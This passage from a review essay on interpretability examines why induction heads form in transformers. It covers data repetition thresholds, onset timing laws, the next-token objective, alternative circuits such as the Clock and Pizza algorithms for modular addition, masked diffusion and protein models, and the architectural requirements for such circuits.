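Aoyama and colleagues then generated artificial text with chosen values of frequency and reliability. A program picked each token using the word-pair statistics of CC-100, but restricted its choices so that the text contained the required number of repeats. They trained 60 small transformers, each with two layers and a 64-token context, on text with ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

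Induction heads formed in one region of this grid and not in the other. To describe the boundary, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the best prefix-matching score in each model, writing P<sub>A</sub> for frequency and P<sub>B</sub> for reliability:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln P<sub>A</sub> + 1.251 ln P<sub>B</sub> + 2.322))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The predicted score is one half where the expression inside σ equals zero, which gives the boundary:

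P<sub>B</sub> = 0.156 × P<sub>A</sub><sup>−0.378</sup>

The formula requires a reliability of about 0.37 when a tenth of tokens are recurrences, and about 0.89 when only one in a hundred is. At 0.89, about nine in ten recurring tokens would have to be followed by the same token as before. Even if every token were a recurrence, the required reliability would not fall below 0.156.

The observed grid matches this fairly well. No model formed an induction head at a reliability of 0.1, whatever the frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed at every reliability tested except 0.1 and 0.2, so the actual threshold there lies between 0.2 and 0.3, somewhat below the formula's 0.37. The difference may arise partly because the curve marks a predicted score of one half, while a weaker head can still count as having formed. The figure of 0.89 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

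Reliability matters more than frequency in determining whether induction heads form. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped, because the product is 0.09 in both cases, but only the first produced induction heads. Copying probably helps little when it is right one time in ten, since ordinary word-pair statistics may then predict nearly as well.

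### Repetition without dependence between neighbours

Aoyama and colleagues also asked whether repetition alone is sufficient. They built nine artificial languages that differed in whether a token depends on the one before it, whether tokens fall into categories whose members behave alike, and whether token frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. They trained models on each language at three levels of repetition.

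When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, the lowest level, induction heads formed in none of the languages. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, they formed only in the Zipfian language that had both categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens. When both were 0.9, they formed in every language with such dependence. Prefix-matching scores showed no induction heads in the three languages where each token was independent of the last, despite the heavy repetition.

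That last result depends on the measure used. Models trained on the independent-token languages at high repetition showed effects like those of induction heads on other measures, including a test of recalling which token went with which. Aoyama and colleagues also point out that the training samples were not truly independent, because imposing repeats on a sequence makes its later tokens depend on its earlier ones. They do not know why the measures give different results, and suggest that heads with low prefix-matching scores might be using another mechanism. If so, changing the data can produce the behaviour without the attention pattern that normally accompanies it, which counts against the data as a cause of the whole cluster.

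### When the heads appear

The onset of induction heads depends on other training settings as well. An update is one adjustment of the weights, the batch size B is the number of sequences that the model processes before each update, and the context size C is the length of those sequences in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues compared 35 models with different settings and model sizes, and located the point in each run where the prefix-matching score began its rapid rise. The number of updates U before that point approximately followed

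U = e<sup>13.26</sup> × B<sup>−0.37</sup> × C<sup>−0.62</sup>

The formula gives an onset of about 2,900 updates for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces this number by 23 per cent, and doubling the context size by 35 per cent. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models, it accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variance in the rest. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had no significant effect.

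With larger batches and contexts, the heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens, because each update uses more text. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by about 55 per cent. The law may fail for very long contexts. In some runs, lengthening the context further made the heads appear later, perhaps because the relevant earlier token became harder to find.

All the networks in Trott's study of previous-token heads came from the Pythia family, which uses one batch size and one context size. The timing law therefore predicts similar onsets, with small differences between model sizes, so the agreement between seeds is only weak evidence that anything particular in the text sets the timing. In the experiment with 64-token pieces, more repetition made the scores rise more steeply but did not make the rise start earlier.

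### Whether repetition produces the whole cluster

A homeostatic mechanism has to produce the cluster of properties, and a rising prefix-matching score shows only one of them. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested more than one property at a time in models trained on ordinary text. They used influence functions to estimate how much the performance of individual attention heads would change if a given training sample counted for more. They then repeated part of the training of four Pythia models, of 14 to 160 million parameters, either duplicating the most influential samples or preventing the models from learning from them.

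These samples made up at most 10 per cent of the total, yet duplicating them accelerated the formation of induction heads, and excluding them delayed or suppressed it. Duplicating or excluding randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were full of repetition and included XML with recurring tags, LaTeX (a typesetting language), program code, database records and strings of meaningless characters. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others, about ten times as strongly as they affected heads of other types.

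The models' in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss from early to late tokens, rose and fell with the prefix-matching scores. This would be expected if repetition produced both. But repetitive text might also improve the use of context in some other way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. They selected samples for previous-token heads separately, so their results do not establish that a single change in the text affects both halves of the circuit.

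Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that the properties can occur separately. They added artificial snippets to natural text while training models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural sequences on average, and this proportion fell steadily to zero. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation.

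The snippets made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. Compared with removing random heads, this did the most damage in the models trained only on natural text. Those models seem to have relied on a few induction heads, while the snippets produced more heads that could do the same job. Few-shot performance is an imperfect measure of what induction heads contribute, because in bigger models it depends largely on function-vector heads. Still, a change in the data that strengthened the attention pattern made the heads with that pattern less important to the model, and Chen and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite.

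The kind of repetition may explain the difference. Random snippets train a model to copy, but they don't resemble the rest of the text. The influential samples in Pythia's corpus were also repetitive, but many were real documents, with names and tags that are useful to track for reasons other than copying. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### Whether repetition maintains the heads

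No special passage triggers the formation of induction heads, and the repetition in the text that favours it continues after the heads have formed. Chen and colleagues found influential samples spread evenly through the stretch of training they examined. Samples from well after the onset of formation worked about as well as the original ones when moved into the period when the heads formed. The heads still developed when the models could learn from only 5 per cent of the samples in that period.

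This makes the data a better candidate for a maintaining cause than something that acts only at the start, such as the random initial weights. But it does not show that repetition maintains the heads. To show that, someone would have to remove the repetition after the heads had formed, and Chen and colleagues changed the data only around the time of formation. In some of Chan and colleagues' image experiments, in-context learning also weakened later in training, although the statistics of the data stayed the same.

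The evidence on final strength is more encouraging, because the models eventually reached comparable prefix-matching scores whether Chen and colleagues duplicated the influential samples or excluded them. Temporarily changing the amount of repetition altered how quickly the heads formed but had little lasting effect. In the experiment with 64-token pieces, scores still differed at the end, but that change lasted throughout training.

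### How wide a range of text will do

Induction heads disappear when repetition in the training data falls below a threshold, so the data cannot be a cause that works under all conditions. A defender of the data explanation might reply that the threshold does not matter in practice. If repetition in ordinary text is always well above this threshold, researchers who train transformers on such text can rely on it to produce induction heads.

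Aoyama and colleagues measured frequency and reliability in four large English-language corpora, and their measurements can be used to check the reply. The table uses their figures for text tokenized with GPT-2's tokenizer. The last column applies the fitted boundary to each frequency.

| Corpus | Length of sequence | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required by the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
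| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 64 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| The Pile | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code and was used to train the Pythia models, is inside the boundary at both sequence lengths. FineWeb and Dolma are inside only at the longer length. CC-100 is outside at both, and at 64 tokens its reliability is less than a quarter of what the boundary requires. So the reply, taken as a claim about the fitted boundary, is wrong for at least one ordinary corpus.

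Yet induction heads formed in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on natural text from CC-100, even with a context of 64 tokens, so the boundary must be too strict for natural text. One difference is that the artificial sequences had repeats only in their second half, so the frequency over a whole sequence was about half the stated value. Correcting for this lowers the reliability required of CC-100 at 64 tokens from 0.30 to about 0.23, still far above 0.07.

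A more promising explanation is that the artificial text repeated every kind of token at the same rate. In real English, "the" recurs constantly with different words after it, which lowers the average reliability. A surname may recur much less often, but it nearly always follows the same first name. A model could learn to copy from the surnames even though the average is unfavourable. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much words differ in this respect, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

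Direct observations support the reply better. Induction heads have formed in models trained with many different settings on natural text from CC-100 and the Pile. The known failures on natural text involve very short contexts. Heads did not form with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, where most sequences contain no repeated pair, and were weak or absent with 32. Ordinary English text is a dependable cause of induction heads in transformers trained with contexts of the usual length, although one can construct text that would not be.

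Code and markup fall within this range, since they supplied many of the most influential samples in the Pythia experiments. Outside written text, the evidence concerns in-context learning more than induction heads. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) notes that bursty and skewed distributions are also abundant in video, and Chan and colleagues used pictures of characters in their experiments, so in both cases the relevant statistics occur without language.

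In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025) studied Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide in a genome. They gave it reasoning tasks written in the letters of DNA, and gave language models the same tasks in ordinary symbols. Both kinds of model improved steadily each time the number of worked examples was multiplied by a fixed factor, so in-context learning does not require training on human language.

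Evo2's ability to learn from worked examples doesn't show that it has induction heads, since that ability may depend mostly on other heads, as it does in larger language models. DNA also has only four letters, none of them rare, and nearly every pair of letters occurs within a short stretch. A head that looked for earlier occurrences of a single letter would find too many matches to be useful. If a genomic model has a comparable circuit, it probably has to match longer runs of letters, and findings about induction heads in language models may not apply to it.

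### Why an induction head and not something else

A cause of the cluster must also favour this circuit over other ways of predicting the same text. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines a task with two solutions. A trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and after its second appearance the model has to predict the same token that followed the first. In every training sequence, the number ℓ of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the token after that trigger and the second trigger.

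If ℓ is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can find the token that followed the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or it can take a positional shortcut and always attend from position 9 to position 5. Both methods give perfect results in training. If a test sequence instead has one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the first pair, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3, so the shortcut fails while the induction rule still works.

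Kawata and colleagues proved that the choice between the two depends on how varied the distances are. If q<sub>ℓ</sub> is the probability of length ℓ in the training data, the relevant measure is

R = max<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ<sub>ℓ</sub>(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

Each value of ℓ strengthens a different positional link, such as from position 9 to 5 or from 11 to 6, so varying ℓ spreads the positional signal across several weaker links. Every sequence with a given trigger strengthens the same content link, from the trigger to the token that followed it earlier. The numerator of R measures the strongest positional link, and the denominator measures the content link. R is 1 when ℓ is always 3, and about 0.27 when ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8. Training produces an induction rule rather than a positional one when R is below a threshold roughly proportional to 1/N,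 where N is the number of different triggers.

Having more triggers makes the induction rule harder to learn because its signal is divided among them. This is compatible with the finding by Chan and colleagues that more classes favour in-context learning, because the effect of a statistic depends on which solution it makes harder to learn. In their image task, the competing solution was memorising labels, which becomes harder with more classes. The answers in the trigger task are random and can't be memorised, so adding triggers weakens the induction rule without weakening the competing solution.

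The distances between repeats in natural text vary widely, which helps explain why language models do not rely on a fixed positional rule. The proof covers only a single attention layer after one gradient step on each of its weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, with AdamW, and saw a similar but more gradual change from the positional shortcut to the induction rule as the distances became more varied.

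Sabry and Belz's experiment shows a limit to how far the training data can determine which circuits form. In some of their runs, the snippets repeated the random tokens in reverse order, as in A B C D E followed by E D C B A. After the second D, the right prediction is C, the token that came before the first D. Models trained with these snippets could have developed heads that copy backwards, but their backward-copying scores stayed close to zero at every model size. The snippets were a small part of the training text, and the natural text around them mostly rewarded forward copying, so a larger proportion of reversed snippets might have produced backward copying. Snippets of forward repetition, however, did increase induction activity at the same proportion.

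The data also do little to constrain how a model builds the induction rule. Kawata and colleagues included the identity of each preceding token in their single-layer model's input, so the model could apply the rule without developing a previous-token head. Varied distances prevent a model from relying on a fixed position, but it could still learn the position-based circuit reported in GPT-2, which works at any distance.

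## The training objective

The statistics of the text determine how much a model could gain by copying. That gain affects the weights only through the training objective, which for a language model is the average loss in predicting the next token.

### What copying saves

Suppose that in some document the token B follows A 40 per cent of the time, and that a model without an induction circuit always gives B a probability of 0.01 there. Now the model raises this to 0.4 and scales down the other tokens to match. Each time B does follow, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.01), or 3.69 nats. Each time something else follows, the loss rises by ln(0.99/0.6), or 0.50 nats, because the other tokens now share a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.99. The average saving at such positions is

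0.4 × 3.69 − 0.6 × 0.50 ≈ 1.18 nats

If a tenth of the positions in the text are like this, the model saves about 0.12 nats per token overall.

A model that copied more strongly, giving B a probability of 0.9, would do worse, reducing its loss by only 0.42 nats on average, because its loss would be so high whenever B did not follow. Next-token prediction therefore rewards copying only to the extent that copying is reliable.

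Opportunities to copy are common. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, about 60 per cent of tokens also appear somewhere in the preceding 4,000 or so. A simple induction rule would predict only some of these tokens.

The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. It has no term for where a head attends or which earlier head it reads from. Any other mechanism that gave B a probability of 0.4 would lower the loss by the same 1.18 nats.

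### Induction heads that count

Nobody knows the true token probabilities in natural text, so it is hard to tell how close a model comes to the lowest possible loss. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by generating sequences from Markov chains, in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. They mostly used two or three different tokens and drew new transition probabilities at random for every sequence, so a model could not succeed by memorising which token tends to follow which.

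A simple formula gives almost the best possible prediction for this task. Let k be the number of different tokens. If the current token i has already been followed by another token N<sub>i</sub> times, and by token j on c<sub>ij</sub> of those occasions, the estimated probability that j comes next is

(c<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (N<sub>i</sub> + k)

Suppose there are three tokens, and the current one has been followed by token 1 four times, token 2 once and token 3 twice. The estimates are 5/10, 2/10 and 3/10. As the sequence gets longer, this rule approaches the Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the best possible without knowing the transition probabilities.

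Two-layer attention-only transformers, trained with the ordinary next-token loss, came close to this optimum. By the end of training, each position in the first layer attended to the position before it. In the second layer, the current token attended to all the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it combines all of those tokens instead of copying one. One-layer transformers did not learn the solution.

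The two-layer models learned in three stages. They first gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted each token according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, ignoring the order. After a long period with little improvement, the loss dropped quickly and the predictions came to match the formula. A version of the task in which each token depends on the previous two produced four stages.

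The second strategy, predicting from simple token counts, seems to have delayed the final solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains for which these counts were uninformative, the models learned the final solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A statistical induction head minimized the loss in both cases, so the location of the minimum cannot explain the delay.

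Edelman and colleagues traced the delay to one layer's dependence on the other. In a simplified model with one set of weights for each layer, the first step of gradient descent already pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens. The first layer's gradient mostly favours the current position at that step, and does not favour the previous position until the second step. The calculation also predicts a temporary tendency to look back three or five positions, which does not help with the task. The same odd-numbered pattern appeared in real transformers, so at least one feature of the developing circuit was a by-product that the objective did not reward.

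*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this study assumes unlimited data, which affects what one can infer about language models. When every sequence comes from a fresh chain, a model can reach a low loss only by using the context, but on a fixed body of text it can also lower the loss through in-weights learning.

### A Bayesian theory of copying

If the objective and the data were enough to explain a circuit, it should be possible to predict the circuit without following the network through training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) try to predict the first half of the induction circuit this way.

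A Bayesian analysis treats all of a network's weights as random draws, then gives each possible network more probability the better it fits the training data. The resulting distribution over networks is called the posterior. An attention pattern is probable under the posterior if it fits the data well and many likely settings of the weights produce it. The second condition favours simple patterns when there is little data.

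The network in the theory has one layer with a single attention head. It receives L random tokens and must output the preceding token at each position. Lavie and colleagues show that the posterior then reduces to a competition between two patterns, one attending to all positions equally and the other only to the preceding position.

With few training sequences, equal attention is more probable than attention to the previous token. Equal attention fits the data badly, so each additional sequence lowers its relative probability, until the previous-token pattern becomes more probable. In ordinary transformers, which use the softmax function to turn scores into attention weights, the theory predicts a sudden jump, because patterns in between are less probable than either extreme. The number of sequences needed for the jump grows roughly as L(ln L)², and was about 300 in the main experiment. Without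 softmax, the network first learns to attend equally to everything and then shifts gradually towards the previous token.

Lavie and colleagues define the posterior "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it", so their prediction does not use the path of training. They found that it closely matched networks trained with Adam and networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent designed to sample from the posterior. With softmax, every Adam run reached the predicted pattern. Without softmax, some runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the published comparison excludes them. The path of training could therefore be left out of the explanation for networks with softmax, but not entirely for those without it.

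The theory covers only part of the induction circuit. The network was trained to output the previous token, so its objective specified the operation that the theory explains. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, and a previous-token head helps with that only if a later head uses its output. Lavie and colleagues chose the previous-token task to make the mathematics tractable, and they name a two-layer model as the natural next step.

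In the theory, the sudden jump also occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear suddenly during a single training run. The two are related if a model trains on new text at every step, because the amount of data it has trained on then grows during the run. But the theory describes networks that have finished learning from a given amount of data, and a language model in the middle of training has not finished learning from the text so far.

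The objective is only part of the explanation in this account. The preference for equal attention comes from the assumed distribution of the weights, and the suddenness comes from softmax, which is part of the architecture.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The main objection to treating the training objective as a cause is that it specifies what a network should compute but not how. The clearest evidence comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The task is simple enough for researchers to work out how a trained network solves it.

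In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks often represented the numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle, but they used these points in two ways.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. To add the angles of two points from their coordinates, a network has to multiply the coordinates together, and attention makes this possible.

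The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, as do the midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 6 and 7. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and the units in its MLP can compute them easily.

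The second method fails for numbers opposite each other on the circle, because every such pair has the same midpoint, the centre. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 share that midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. In one network, a single circle gave 33 per cent accuracy and three circles gave 91 per cent.

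The two algorithms also leave different traces in the scores that a network gives to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the formulas are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza network's predictions less confident when a and b are far apart. In a network without normal attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles and found that the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

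"The Clock and the Pizza" varied the strength of attention continuously, from fixed and uniform to normal, while keeping the modular addition task and the training set the same. Networks with weak attention mostly used the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly used the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards stronger attention. Both algorithms solved the task perfectly, so the difference came from the architecture rather than the training objective.

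Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what these networks were doing. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The results may differ partly because Zhong and colleagues tried an unusually wide range of settings and applied a strict test for circles.

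### The same family of circuits, different members

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the set, subject to a few rules. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, since doing one reordering after another gives another reordering.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups and proposed that they all use one method. In this method, the network turns each element into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. To combine a and b, it multiplies their matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. A group has several suitable sets of matrices, known as its irreducible representations, and a network can use one or several of them. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which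 the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguished a strong form of universality, in which networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they follow the same principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found support only for the weak form. When they trained one network design from 50 random seeds on the reorderings of five objects, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in how many. Still, most learned two, usually the same two, and none learned the largest representation.

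Chughtai and colleagues' experiments also showed that the average loss on the training examples does not determine which solution a network learns. The networks first memorised the training examples, and only much later learned a method that worked on new ones, but both solutions gave a low training loss. The experiments used weight decay, and the same switch occurred with another technique that discourages memorising. If weight decay counts as part of the objective, then the objective does favour some solutions over others.

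Later work disputed even the shared method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and concluded that they sort the reorderings into cosets, which are equal-sized classes within a group. It warns that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until researchers test it thoroughly. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), both accounts correctly describe individual neurons but do not explain precisely how the neurons work together. The 2024 paper's own explanation failed for some of the 100 networks it checked. Some of the apparent variety in how networks solve these tasks may therefore come from differences in how researchers describe the networks.

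### Whether the solutions share one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that this happened with the Clock and the Pizza. They hold that both are versions of a single algorithm that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory.

The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 10 is on both.

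This does not work directly for addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. A typical neuron responds to its inputs in a wave with some frequency f, and so is active for a set of answers that are close together once the numbers are arranged on a suitable circle. Neurons with one frequency narrow down the answer only roughly, but several frequencies together single it out. In the simplest version, the network's score for an answer k is

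h(k) = Σ<sub>f</sub> cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

where n is the modulus. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, while at a wrong answer the waves mostly disagree.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for n = 59 to give a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its score, and seven are enough for n = 590. Earlier studies had found between three and seven frequencies in networks of this kind.

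In experiments with MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, the numbers of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve, with one clear exception. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned encoding of the numbers used about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They could also replace the neurons in the first layer with idealised waves, usually without loss of accuracy. After they rescaled the frequencies, the waves in Clock and Pizza networks looked alike.

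*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using geometry. It shows that the disc of midpoints in the Pizza algorithm is a flattened version of a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface that describes all pairs of points on two circles. It suggests that universality probably holds for modular addition, but it studied only that task.

These results weaken the claim that networks solve the same task in unrelated ways, but they do not remove the objection. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different. A researcher who knew only that a network followed the template could not tell whether it multiplied coordinates or took midpoints.

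The induction circuit has the same problem, because its key-shifting and position-based versions follow one template. If the training objective explains only that template, we can use it to predict that a new model will copy repeated sequences, but not that the model will use the standard pair of heads.

Godey and Artzi provide direct evidence that the objective does not require language models to have the usual number of induction heads. They added a component that can point to an earlier position and output the token there. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without it, using the same text and next-token loss and no separate reward for copying. On the usual test with a repeated random sequence, here 128 tokens in total, the largest models had 13 to 15 induction heads without the component and 4 with it.

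The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Those with full attention in at least some layers predicted repeated sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequences got longer. Godey and Artzi conclude that the new component takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. Some induction heads still formed, so the component reduced the need for them but did not eliminate it.

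### Changing the objective on the same text

These experiments all keep the objective fixed and vary something else. Varying only the objective is harder, because the loss is an average over the training data. Counting every error on a passage twice has the same average effect as including the passage twice. A change in the loss can therefore be equivalent to a change in the data, and researchers can separate the two causes only by training models to do different things with the same text.

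Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only transformers of one to three layers on two objectives. Half of the models predicted the next token. The others were masked diffusion models, for which training replaces a random share of the tokens in each sequence with a mask symbol and the model has to predict the missing tokens from the rest. Such a model can generate text by starting with only masks and filling them in over several rounds. Both groups trained on FineWeb-Edu for the same number of steps, with three seeds for each design.

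Both objectives produced induction in models with two or three layers, but not in models with one layer. Induction appeared abruptly during training, somewhat earlier in the diffusion models. Catruna and Radoi measured it by how much a repetition raised the log probability of the correct token. In two-layer diffusion models, the gain was 4.13 nats when the matching passage came earlier in the text and 4.07 nats when it came later.

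The induction circuit had changed to suit the diffusion task. Suppose a text contains "Mira Voss met" and, elsewhere, "Mira [mask] met". In a next-token model, the induction head can form its query from the current token, "Mira". A diffusion model predicts the missing token at the mask, and every mask token is identical, so the query has to come from first-layer heads that record the neighbouring tokens.

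| | Next-token model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Token at the position of the prediction | "Mira" | A mask symbol |
| Source of the query | The token itself | A previous-token or next-token head |
| Source of the key | A previous-token head | The same head that supplied the query |
| Where the match can be | Earlier in the text | Earlier or later |

Catruna and Radoi analysed this circuit in six diffusion models. Each had one main previous-token head, one main next-token head and four or five induction heads in the following layer. Removing the main previous-token head lowered the induction score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and removing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 nats.

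When the two routes conflicted, with the left neighbour of the mask pointing to one answer and the right neighbour to another, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

Several properties of the cluster therefore survive the change of objective together: the attention to the matching token, the copying, the dependence on a previous-token head and the sudden onset. This suggests that next-token prediction in particular is not essential. It may be enough that a model has to predict tokens from a context in which they recur. But findings about one kind of model would not carry over to the other without correction, because under the new objective the composition involves the query as well as the key, and half of the circuit attends to later tokens.

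The comparison does not completely isolate the objective, because next-token models can attend only to earlier positions, while the diffusion models could attend in both directions. Some of the differences depend on the diffusion models' access to later tokens. When Catruna and Radoi hid the nearest tokens to the right of the mask, the induction score of the two-layer diffusion models fell from 4.39 nats to 2.23, below the next-token models' 3.46.

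A cleaner experiment would train a model to predict masked tokens using only the tokens before them. Training a model to predict the next token while giving it access to later tokens would be useless, because it would copy the answer from its input.

Larger models trained to fill in gaps in very different data also have induction heads. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million), in *Induction Meets Biology*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden ones. Proteins often contain repeated segments, and both models correctly filled in a gap in an exact repeat at least 99 per cent of the time. When the two copies differed slightly, as they often do after mutations, accuracy was about 79 per cent.

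In ESM-3, Pomerants and colleagues identified 149 attention heads that consistently mattered for inexact repeats. A small group were induction heads, which attended from the gap to the corresponding place in the other copy and promoted the amino acid there. Another 99 resembled previous-token heads but attended to positions at a range of fixed distances. With only 20 standard amino acids, matching a single neighbour would be as uninformative as matching a single letter of DNA.

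The induction heads in these models also received much of their input through MLPs, some of whose neurons respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. This lets the model align two segments that are no longer identical. So even protein models trained with a masked objective attend to the matching position and copy from it, but they don't have the simple link from one previous-token head to one induction head.

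## Constraints set by the architecture

Copying lowers the training loss on repetitive text, but training can produce a copying circuit only if the network's architecture allows one. Researchers study this constraint by proving what a given architecture can compute, and by changing the architecture and retraining.

### What each part of a transformer contributes

The previous-token head attends by position and the induction head by content. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough to implement this circuit. In its construction, the first layer uses only relative position (how far back a token is), and the second uses only the match between query and key.

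A transformer needs information about token order, or the first head in an induction circuit could not distinguish the preceding token from one fifty places back. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. Other designs, including those that Olsson and colleagues studied, use position only to compute attention scores, which rules out the position-based version of the circuit.

Causal masking stops each position from attending to later ones, so the induction circuit can copy only from earlier text. Induction heads can also form without causal masking, as they did in Catruna and Radoi's masked diffusion models.

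Finally, a later layer has to read what an earlier one wrote. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers tested this dependence in a two-layer transformer that had learned an in-context task. They held the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. By the end of training, the first-layer heads affected the output almost entirely through the second layer, although earlier they had also helped directly.

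### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head's attention score for "Voss" cannot depend on whether "Mira" came just before it, because no earlier head has recorded that. Olsson and colleagues say this is why induction heads never formed in their one-layer models.

A single layer might still produce the right output in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, asked how large such a layer would have to be. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension (the length of the vector at each position) and p the number of bits in each number. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer that solves the task for every sequence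 of length n must satisfy

hmp ≥ cn

for some fixed positive c. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed and p has to grow only as the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary has no more than n tokens.

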